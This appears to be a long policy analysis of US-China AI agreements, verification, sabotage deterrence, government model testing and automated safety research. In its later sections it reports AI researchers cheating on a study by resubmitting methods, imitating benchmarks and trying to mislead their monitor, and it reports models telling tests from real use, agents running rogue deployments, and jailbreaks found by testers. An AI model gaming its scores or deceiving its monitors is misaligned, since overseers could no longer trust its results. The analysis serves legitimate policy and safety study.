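| The United States expects 60 per cent of control after a race, not half | 2.9 |

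The result for copying is the most worrying, because a China that copied less would catch up sooner, and the 81 per cent figure is based on judgement rather than measurement. The last row points to a different problem, which is that China has less to gain from keeping its promise if it expects to come off worse in any division of power.

Rival countries could limit new chips as well as new AI models. If computing power stopped growing, the advantage a country could gain by waiting to cheat would stop growing too. But both countries would have to give up chips that hospitals, banks and other ordinary customers want.

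Even 18.9 months may be an overestimate, because it assumes a 40 per cent risk that a race ends in catastrophe. That figure is invented, and the agreement does worse at both 80 and 28 per cent. At 80 per cent, the risk Gan uses in the main simulation, racing is so dangerous that a country that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting, which means its threat to restart is not credible. The agreement then works only from about month 6 to month 10, after safety research has made a race less deadly. At 28 per cent, the agreement is worth so little that it fails almost immediately.

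A short agreement might not be worth the trouble. In Gan's simulations, a 12-month pause by both countries lowers the risk of a catastrophe to 27 per cent, hardly better than the 29 per cent from an American pause alone. The benefit of an agreement is that both countries can wait longer. A joint pause of 24 months lowers the risk to 7 per cent, as long as the first country to finish then ends the danger from the other. Otherwise, the risk is still 79 per cent.

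### What inspectors would have to check

Plan A would involve a series of checks, each harder than the one before. Each country would declare its computing power, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. Companies could train models only in audited data centres and would have to open their research to scrutiny.

Chips are the easiest part of AI development to count because they are physical objects made in a few factories. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) suggest that governments monitor shipments, keep inventories, add features that report a chip's location, and check that owners really scrap obsolete chips. Their main aim is to keep chips away from terrorists, but the same records would help enforce a treaty. But the US government currently cannot reliably track even the chips that American companies design, as the smuggling and relabelling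 of Nvidia chips shows. It knows less about the chips that Huawei makes for customers in China.

Satellites can find many large data centres, but they cannot show what the chips inside are doing. A country could also spread a secret programme over many smaller sites or rent computing power abroad.

To check a training run, inspectors would need records of what the chips had done and a way to tell whether those records were complete. This would be especially difficult during a pause that allowed safety research, because safety researchers also train and test models. OpenAI took more than a week to notice what agents were doing on its own computers. A foreign inspector would know the systems less well and would face people trying to hide something.

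Governments can currently verify much less than a pause would require. They can test any model that a rival releases openly, as Britain and the United States did with Kimi K3, and they can locate many large data centres, but no treaty gives American or Chinese officials the right to enter each other's. Although a country in a race fears its rival's secret research most, an agreement on that research would therefore be much harder to check than one on how companies release models.

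Inspections could also make a country less secure. Gan cites the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can endanger a country. An inspector who understands a training run well enough to recognise cheating may also learn how to copy it. Gan's monitoring cost leaves out this risk, so the true figure is probably higher, and doubling Gan's figure makes the agreement impossible from the start.

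### The case against treaties

In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) argue that the United States should talk to other countries about AI safety but should not accept binding limits. They think that countries cheat on treaties when their security is at stake and that authoritarian governments would never really be bound, so any limit on American AI would give the country's rivals a chance to catch up. The Soviet germ weapons programme supports their claim about cheating, because it continued in secret after the Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention banning such weapons.

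But the treaty Moscow broke had no inspections, so the lesson may be to sign only agreements that inspectors can check. McBride and Thierer reply that this is impossible for AI because inspectors would need deep access to models, data and private code, which neither companies nor governments are likely to give them. They add that nuclear weapons were easier to monitor because they needed rare, expensive and bulky parts, whereas advanced AI is getting cheaper to build.

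This is their best argument, but it applies less well to the most capable new models, which still need huge numbers of chips even though the price of matching an old model may fall quickly. A treaty could start by covering only the largest data centres, but it would have to extend to smaller ones as researchers learned to get the same results with fewer chips. That too could limit how long an agreement would work.

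They also point out that people cannot agree on what "safe" or "aligned" AI is even within one country, so rival countries have little chance of agreeing. This is a good objection to treaties full of broad principles, but it matters less for a limit on the size of training runs, since two governments can agree on a number without sharing values.

### Does China want restraint?

In public, China's leaders sound more willing than Trump to cooperate on AI safety. When Xi Jinping and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Xi said that their countries should prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). On the same day, Trump said he opposed global rules that could hold the technology back, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI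 Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

Xi's words are weak evidence that China would slow down. A country that is behind has an interest in rules that restrain the one ahead, and Xi did not offer to pause anything. China's actions are mixed evidence. It regulates AI at home and has delayed a chatbot for safety checks, but its rules are partly meant to control what citizens can read. McBride and Thierer note that it also declined to sign a non-binding statement on the responsible military use of AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, who says China's armed forces want AI to help them make decisions faster than their enemies.

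Chinese companies have made safety commitments, but these cover matters such as testing and security, not the pace of development. Zhipu signed a set of international commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, made voluntary commitments of their own that December. The companies' behaviour since then suggests that they mainly want to catch up. Moonshot, for instance, released Kimi K3 openly, which it cannot undo.

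The evidence suggests that Beijing wants to avoid accidents and have a say in the rules, but not that it would accept a freeze that left it in second place. To get China to agree to a freeze, the United States might have to offer something, such as access to better chips or a share of the benefits from American AI. Washington is currently tightening its chip controls instead.

### Threatening sabotage instead

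Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, and his co-authors think countries can restrain one another without a treaty. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear war. If one country tried to gain a monopoly on power through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start by secretly spoiling its training runs and, if that failed, attack its data centres. The threat of sabotage is meant to deter every country from trying.

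A rival has two reasons to carry out its threat of sabotage. If the leader loses control of its AI, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it may be able to dominate everyone else. Hendrycks and colleagues believe sabotage is easy enough that the AI powers already face this threat from one another. To keep the situation stable, they recommend that countries explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let others see some of what happens inside them.

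MAIM needs less trust than a treaty and could help enforce one. In Gan's game, a country can respond to cheating only by racing again, and that threat may be too dangerous to be believable. Sabotage would stop the cheating without restarting the race.

Its critics doubt that the threat would work as well as nuclear deterrence. Peter Wildeford, an AI forecaster, says there is no clear point at which a project becomes threatening enough to attack. A nuclear strike is obvious, but progress towards superintelligence may look like an ordinary product launch. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, calls this an observability problem. A country might miss the signs and act too late, or misread them and attack a harmless project.

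A cyberattack might also delay a rival by only weeks, because a company can restore a damaged model from a backup and repair its security. Damage from bombing a data centre would take longer to repair, but an attack on American or Chinese soil could start a war between nuclear powers. MAIM doesn't require a rival to sign an agreement, but it does require much of the same information about data centres that inspectors would need, because a country can deter only what it can detect.

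One of its authors, Alexandr Wang, now leads AI at Meta. In a 22 November essay quoted by VOA, he wrote that it is "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of AI a thousand times smarter than people. The kind of deterrence he helped propose can stop one country from dominating another, but it does much less if several countries approach that level of AI together and none looks threatening enough to attack.

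### A deal after a disaster

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the brothers who founded the AI security company Gladstone AI, expect rival countries to make informal deals after a disaster. The Cold War offers some support for this. The United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Cuba in October 1962, and the next year they set up a hotline between their capitals and signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests. Liao expects something similar with military AI, with deadly mistakes continuing "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider".

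Leaders can make informal deals in days, without needing a legislature to ratify them. A catastrophe that frightened rival governments might also change the scores in Gan's game, because they would value racing less.

Yet waiting for a disaster is a poor plan. Each country might blame the other for it, especially if nobody could tell an accident from an attack. Unless governments had already prepared inspectors and methods for tracking chips, they also could not check each other's promises. And the Cuban crisis helped only because both sides survived it. If the disaster is an irreversible loss of control, there will be no deal afterwards. The possibility of a Harris-style bargain is therefore a better reason to prepare now than to wait.

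### The US-China dialogue

The attack on Hugging Face was far from a catastrophe, but about two months later the United States and China agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House announced the channel at the end of Xi's visit to Washington on 25 September, along with a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. Officials from the two countries had discussed AI during trade talks earlier that month, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) calls those discussions candid and constructive.

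The two governments published nearly the same text, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. The main difference is the name of the dialogue, which Washington calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing calls the "AI Dialogue". The governments also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

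Much about the channel is still undecided. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country would be a likely reason to use it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests reserving it for serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. As of 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statements about who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

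A government also can't warn its rival about incidents it hasn't heard of. Triolo thinks each country would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. Even such a requirement might not have helped in July, when Hugging Face knew of the attack before OpenAI did.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the dialogue to go further, and said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange good methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). This could make a future treaty easier to reach, since countries that test models in the same way would more easily agree on which ones were dangerous.

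The talks in Shenzhen nine days later produced a promise about weapons. Bessent told CNBC that both presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). President Biden and Xi had made a similar promise in November 2024, but only about nuclear weapons.

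The new promise is broader but vaguer. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks includes it. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned human control of AI but no limits on military systems. It is also unclear, according to the Czech article, what counts as human involvement. A commander might approve each strike, or approve a whole operation once and leave the rest to the machine. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says neither government has explained how anyone would check that the promise is being kept.

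Nothing agreed so far would slow down frontier AI in either country. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows, because the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He still thinks talks could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

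Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. The dispute over chips will probably take up much of their time. China threatened to retaliate after Washington tightened its chip controls in November, and a truce in their trade war runs out in January, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. If they turn to AI, they could settle who answers the incident channel and which incidents require a call. That would be a modest step, but neither country would have to slow down to take it.

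## How well do governments understand frontier AI today?

A government may learn of an AI incident months late, even when the incident involves its own services. In June 2026, an incident involved access to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered it in August, and the Australian government received notice in September. A law requiring companies to report incidents immediately would have shortened only the delay between discovery and notice, because OpenAI itself took at least a month to find out.

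Governments can also look for dangers in advance by testing models. Their access to those models varies a great deal from country to country.

### Britain tests models that companies lend it

Britain's AISI has run the same hacking tests since 2023, so it can compare each new model with older ones. Anthropic let it examine Claude Mythos Preview early, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. OpenAI said AISI had been attacking its safeguards against biological misuse every week since May 2025, using tools the public does not have, as reported in BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025).

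In AISI's simpler hacking tests, a model must break into a target and find a hidden "flag". AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview solved 73 per cent of the expert-level exercises. No model could solve any of these before April 2025. But each exercise tests one skill, and a real attack requires dozens of steps in the right order. AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", the simulated 32-step attack on a company network that it later used to test Kimi K3.

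The attacker's goal is to steal data from a protected internal database, which requires exploring the network, exploiting flaws, stealing passwords and moving between machines. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), AISI divided the 32 steps into nine milestones so that a model gets credit for partial progress. In the original version of the test, the model worked as an agent with Kali Linux, a standard collection of hacking tools. Each run of Mythos Preview could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

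Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten runs, the first time any model had done so. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI later tested a newer version, which succeeded in six of ten runs. It also became the first model to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves attacking industrial equipment.

By a standard calculation, three successes in ten runs are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, so the rise from three to six could be chance. The success on Cooling Tower is better evidence that the newer version had improved. Both versions had the same name, so a government that tests a model only once may soon have an outdated picture of it.

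The simulated network was also easier to attack than many real ones, because nobody was defending it and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once it had a way in, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

Officials can use this result to focus their warnings on small organisations with weak security. AISI advised organisations to install updates, restrict access and keep good logs. Officials cannot use the result to tell a bank that it is safe. AISI is now planning tests with active defenders, which would provide more evidence about banks.

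Officials have less control over what companies release. When AISI tested GPT-5.5 in the spring, it found a universal jailbreak, one that works on almost any forbidden request, in six hours. OpenAI said it fixed the problem, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI could not properly check the final safeguards before the model's public release, which OpenAI had no obligation to delay.

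### The American government asks for access

CAISI, the American testing centre, also works under voluntary agreements. It has had trouble finding a leader. According to Transformer, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, and then changed its mind while he was starting the job.

Trump's order of 2 June 2026 gave the most important new role to the NSA instead. *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) directs agencies to create a classified test of models' hacking ability. The NSA's director then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order also set up a clearinghouse where agencies and companies coordinate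 finding and fixing software flaws.

The order says that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence. It also defines dangerous models only by their hacking ability, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at helping someone make a pathogen might not be covered. Senator Mark Warner welcomed the order but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled", Newsday reports.

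The public cannot judge how well the framework works because the White House has kept it confidential. Officials went through it with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 3 and 4 August, according to Goryachev's *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (2026). A month later, 28 groups, ranging from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, called for its release (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). They argued that Congress needs to see the framework before it writes a law, and that sharing it only with the largest companies puts smaller ones at a disadvantage. The case for keeping the rules secret is much weaker than the case for keeping the test questions secret, which companies could train their models on.

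Knowledge is also uneven within the government. In the spring, the NSA was reportedly using Mythos Preview, while the short-staffed CISA reportedly had no access. The June order directed CISA to make better defensive tools available to hospitals, banks and utilities, including covered models where appropriate.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord that encourages companies to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" (quoted in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). The accord left open who would pay the auditors, how much they would see and who they would report to, so it may do little to inform the government.

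### Europe can demand answers

The European Union has the strongest legal powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and source code from a developer, and if the documents are not enough, it can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce that risk or withdraw the model from the European market. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

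The Commission may also learn about some models before their release, because developers have to notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 computing operations in training. But the act mainly covers models that companies place on the European market. It largely exempts research before release, and a model that a company uses only internally can fall outside it.

These powers are four months old, so nobody can yet say how well the Commission will use them. A right to inspect source code is of little use without people who know what to look for. Britain, by contrast, has experienced testers, but they need developers' permission to examine models.

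### China checks what the public will see

China also has legal power over its developers. A company must pass a security assessment before it offers a generative AI service to the public, a requirement that delayed Baidu's chatbot. Under a 2024 standard, companies test their models with at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90 per cent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. Forbidden content includes discrimination, false information and anything that violates "core socialist values". A model that avoids such content could pass even if it were very good at hacking.

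Some Chinese researchers test AI models for the more dangerous abilities. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has published tests of models' hacking skills, their biological knowledge and the risk of losing control of them. In February 2025, several Chinese institutions formed the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that represents the country in meetings with foreign safety institutes. Outsiders know little about what these researchers tell the government or whether officials act on it.

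Frazier and Rozenshtein mention that the education mandate China announced in April is meant to produce more AI experts and a more AI-literate public. That could give the government more people able to examine models, but not for several years. For now, Beijing can inspect its own companies' models whenever it likes, but not the most capable American ones.

### Embedded evaluators

Amodei wants independent "embedded evaluators" to work inside AI companies. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* explains that they could watch a model's training and question the staff, whereas an ordinary tester sees only the finished model. Amodei promised on 12 September to give them employee-level access, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it.

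Anthropic's first choice, the consulting firm Accenture, was odd because Anthropic pays for the work directly and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess.

Anthropic's agreement with METR in October was much better. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees got company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment staff. METR can publish without approval, and Anthropic may remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data. If it does, METR can say what kind of information is missing and whether it thinks the removal was justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

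OpenAI has moved more cautiously. From 21 July to 11 August, it let one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, test the system that monitors its agents. Someone accompanied the researchers on site, and their computers could not leave the premises. The researchers found several weaknesses and gave OpenAI a 61-page report, but the public got only a summary. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI could redact the summary and that the researchers could not disclose those redactions on their own. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses in its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified the fixes.

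On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators. Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise.

| | METR at Anthropic | The four evaluators at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | Selected models, data and researchers; no access to the company's internal chat |
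| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Agreed questions, such as whether one large training run produced bad behaviour |
| Time | No end date announced | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo Research |
| Publication | No approval needed, with narrow redactions | Differs by evaluator; Transluce cannot publish results about models used only internally |

None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. METR proposed a broader survey of misbehaviour than OpenAI accepted. OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers in October, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Either way, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators.

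So far Anthropic has largely kept its promise and OpenAI has not, although OpenAI's agreements are a first phase and could grow. Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. But a bank inspector works for the government and can pass on confidential findings to officials with the power to act. METR is a non-profit, so unless a company agrees to share more, officials read the same redacted report as everyone else.

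### Who pays for the checking

American public funding is far below the 2021 commission's target, and private money pays for much of the work of understanding AI. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

Companies can afford the research, but they also decide how much of it to do. Frazier and Rozenshtein note that critics have accused OpenAI of using too little of its computing power to study how to control its models. University researchers have less reason to avoid awkward questions but far fewer resources. A team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette, for example, had to use the National AI Research Resource to study the security problems that AI coding assistants create. Public money is especially useful for such work because few companies want to pay someone to find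 faults in their products.

### Models that never leave the laboratory

Governments know least about models that companies use only internally, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Even the developer's own tests may not show what such a model will do. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes letting some staff use a model trained for very long tasks. The model failed in new ways that OpenAI's tests before deployment had missed, and the company paused access. A government that had examined the model for 30 days with similar tests might have missed these failures too.

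Estimates of how fast AI is improving also depend on whether they include internal models. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has nearly doubled in speed since October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that, judging only by released models, the same period could be explained as one big jump with no change in the underlying rate. A government that relies on public models could therefore miss the start of the acceleration that Amodei fears.

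The study also shows the limits of what outsiders can learn, because Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of what might slow the acceleration. METR said that some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk were missing from the public version. A government deciding whether it has one year or five to prepare would want that information.

Outsiders have still learned some important things. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR judged that the companies' internal agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without permission, but could not make them hard to shut down. This described the danger fairly well several months before the attack on Hugging Face. METR has also criticised a company that gave it access. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic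 had not adequately supported its conclusions about the risks of automated AI research, partly because it relied on a small staff survey.

Congress may soon try to pass a law giving the government more of this information. Democrats won both houses in November, and Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting a bill to require more reporting of safety incidents, as well as disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models. A new caucus of more than two dozen House members from both parties also plans to use its members' contacts in industry and intelligence to investigate AI failures as they happen, though it would still need someone to tell it that a failure had occurred.

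### Has knowledge changed any decision?

The clearest example came in June 2026, just after Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to selected organisations. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, as Tech Policy Press explains. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it shut both models down for everyone.

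Officials acted because they had heard that someone could get around Fable's safeguards. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that the discovery came from Amazon and five other companies testing the model. SiliconANGLE (2026) instead linked the order to AISI. AISI's head of safeguard testing had said on 9 June that his team got past the safeguards within hours. After two more days, the team could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* notes that the company disagreed with the order.

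The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, but neither side explained what had changed, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.

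New information therefore quickly changed what the American government did. But the government seems to have learned of the problem from companies or from Britain, not from its own tests. Its response was also crude, since it took the models away from American defenders for more than two weeks. The controls covered the use of two finished models, not the training of the next ones.

Britain's AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 a few weeks earlier, which sounds more serious than the narrow one Anthropic described in Fable 5. The institute could tell OpenAI about it but could not make the company wait. The US Commerce Department, by contrast, could take a model offline within a day, ten days after Trump signed an order promising no mandatory licensing.

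## Does understanding come from moving fast or from taking time?

Britain's testers found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 in six hours, but they could not have looked for it before OpenAI built the model. Supporters of speed conclude that a country has to keep building new models to learn how they fail. Supporters of a slowdown reply that explaining and repairing a fault takes far longer than finding it, and that companies have often moved on to the next model by then. A country that slows down will understand AI less well if understanding depends mainly on having the newest models, but slowing down is one way to gain time for study if time matters more.

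### What only the newest models can show

Some dangers do not exist until a model is capable enough to cause them. Nobody could have watched hundreds of AI agents organise an attack on a message board before agents were able to do it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) point out in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* that some failures have no benchmarks because they are new in frontier models or were too minor in weaker models to measure.

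A company at the frontier also has more influence over how others build AI. In his November essay, Amodei says he tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practices. He thinks this works best for the leading company, but concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

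These are good reasons to build a new model, but not to build its successor immediately. Researchers can keep studying a model while the company delays the next one. Rapid development gives them more models to study but less time with each. A long halt is a bigger problem, because it could leave them with models too weak to show the dangers that matter, as Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have done. Short delays after each new model mostly avoid this problem.

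### Can AI do the safety research?

Another argument for speed is that powerful AI could do much of the safety research itself. An older Anthropic statement, *Core Views on AI Safety*, gives the early example of Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against written principles, so the company needs less human feedback. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues, two of whom are at Anthropic, reported how much further this could go.

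They built "automated alignment researchers" from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and asked them to fix ten known faults in small open-weight models. The faults included deception, agreeing with users' mistakes, and obeying instructions that an attacker had hidden in a document. For each fault, the work went like this:

1. Four AI agents surveyed the published research.
2. Five automated researchers worked in parallel. Each proposed a training method, wrote a short paper about it and submitted its code to an AI monitor. The monitor rejected methods that copied a stronger model's answers or used test data.
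3. Each approved method got about 30 minutes of training on one powerful chip.
4. A separate program scored the retrained model on three to five safety benchmarks. It disqualified models that had become clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.
5. The automated researchers shared their results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

A method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the original model and a perfect one. A method scored zero overall unless it improved the model's results on every benchmark, so the automated researchers could not succeed by concentrating on the easiest one.

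For all ten faults, the top-ranked method also improved results on a benchmark the automated researchers had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues chose for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Training against only one benchmark did not produce improvements that carried over in this way.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, for ideas on seven of the faults, and gave each researcher up to eight hours. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so. An automated researcher cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human.

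This comparison favours the machines, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, while the automated result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so owed something to luck. Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct contest. But they also started 30 new automated runs from a human idea, and these did no better than runs where the AI chose its own direction.

Another experiment is closer to what AI companies hope to do. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65 per cent on a simulated audit of its behaviour. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. If the result holds up, companies could use each generation of AI to make the next one safer. But Claude Sonnet 5 was trying to raise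 the score on that same audit, which covered only the ten faults, and Anthropic had already given the early version some alignment training.

The automated researchers also relied heavily on what people already knew. When they tried to correct the habit of agreeing with users' mistakes, 98 per cent of their methods built on one published approach. In a single trial, Chen and colleagues removed the survey of earlier research, and the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent. The study also tested only whether AI could correct faults, not whether it could explain them.

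Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to open-ended research, where answers are hard to check. Much of the work on controlling superintelligence is probably of this kind.

The study supports taking time at least as much as it supports speed, because Claude Opus 4.8 already exists, and companies that paused tomorrow could still set thousands of copies of it to work on safety. Even a country without a frontier laboratory could do some of this research, since the code is public, anyone can download the small models, and each attempt needs only one chip. The country would still have to rent Claude or find an open-weight substitute.

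### Why safety knowledge falls behind

Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability even with automated researchers. Their system could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour of training to test. But some faults may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and researchers may need many such runs to see them reliably. A smarter researcher could choose better experiments but would still have to wait for them to finish.

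Researchers also need tests they can trust. Bengio and colleagues reported that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. A training method that made a model better at spotting tests could therefore appear to work while teaching the model to behave well only when observed. In their experiments with larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that had this effect.

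Chen and colleagues also found that the automated researchers cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 cases, an automated researcher resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Others imitated the benchmarks in their training data or tried to mislead the monitor that approved their plans. The cheating did not affect the methods that the study reported as best.

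Some of the cheats were easy to catch because they wrote down what they were doing. One described the scoring as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Chen and colleagues say their automated researchers were not trying hard to avoid detection. A more capable system might hide its intentions, so the 2.4 per cent figure is a minimum and may be a poor guide to future models.

If researchers could see what happens inside a model, they would not have to rely on its behaviour or its written reasoning. In April 2025, Amodei compared this goal to a highly accurate MRI scan. He thought recent breakthroughs had given researchers a real chance of success. But he also thought AI as a whole was further ahead than this research and advancing very quickly.

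Anthropic's newer method of translating a model's internal operations into text is a step towards such a scan, but at its current cost a company could probably use it to check only a small part of what a widely used model does. Even an accurate translation of what a model is computing now would not prove how it will behave in untested situations.

### What a year of safety research is worth

Gan's model helps to show exactly what the two sides disagree about. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan calculates the danger at any moment as

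danger = (danger from the current model + danger from advancing to a stronger one) × e^(−*S*)

Danger here is roughly the chance of a catastrophe per month, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Each increase of 0.69 in *S* halves the danger. *S* grows each month by

σ × *y*

where σ (the "yield") is how much a month of safety research adds at the usual level of effort, and *y* rises with the share of computing power that goes to safety.

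Gan sets σ at about 0.086, so a month of research at the usual level removes about 8 per cent of the danger from every later model. A year of extra research adds 1.03 to *S*, which cuts the danger to about 36 per cent of what it would have been (e^(−1.03) ≈ 0.36). The table applies the same formula to other periods and yields.

| Extra safety research | Danger left if the yield is half Gan's figure | Danger left at Gan's figure | Danger left if the yield is three times as high |
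|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 88% | 77% | 46% |
| 6 months | 77% | 60% | 21% |
| 12 months | 60% | 36% | 5% |
| 24 months | 36% | 13% | 0.2% |

Six months of very productive research would therefore help more than a year at Gan's figure of 36 per cent. But nobody has measured how much a given amount of research reduces the risk. Gan worked backwards from the AI Futures Project's judgement that strict safety rules would reduce the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 40 per cent, and treated those rules as a one-year pause. The 36 per cent figure restates that judgement, so it is not evidence that a year would help this much.

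In the model, safety can also fall far behind. When development runs at full speed for 18 months, the danger, before accounting for safety knowledge, rises more than a thousandfold. Safety research over the same period cuts that danger to about a fifth. The steep rise is an assumption too, but anyone who accepts it has to explain how research could keep up.

A company could try to keep up by putting more resources into safety research instead of waiting. Gan assumes that a company moving all its computing power into safety research, 20 times the usual share, would learn only about 2.7 times as fast. This assumption may be too pessimistic if automated researchers become good enough to turn more chips directly into more research.

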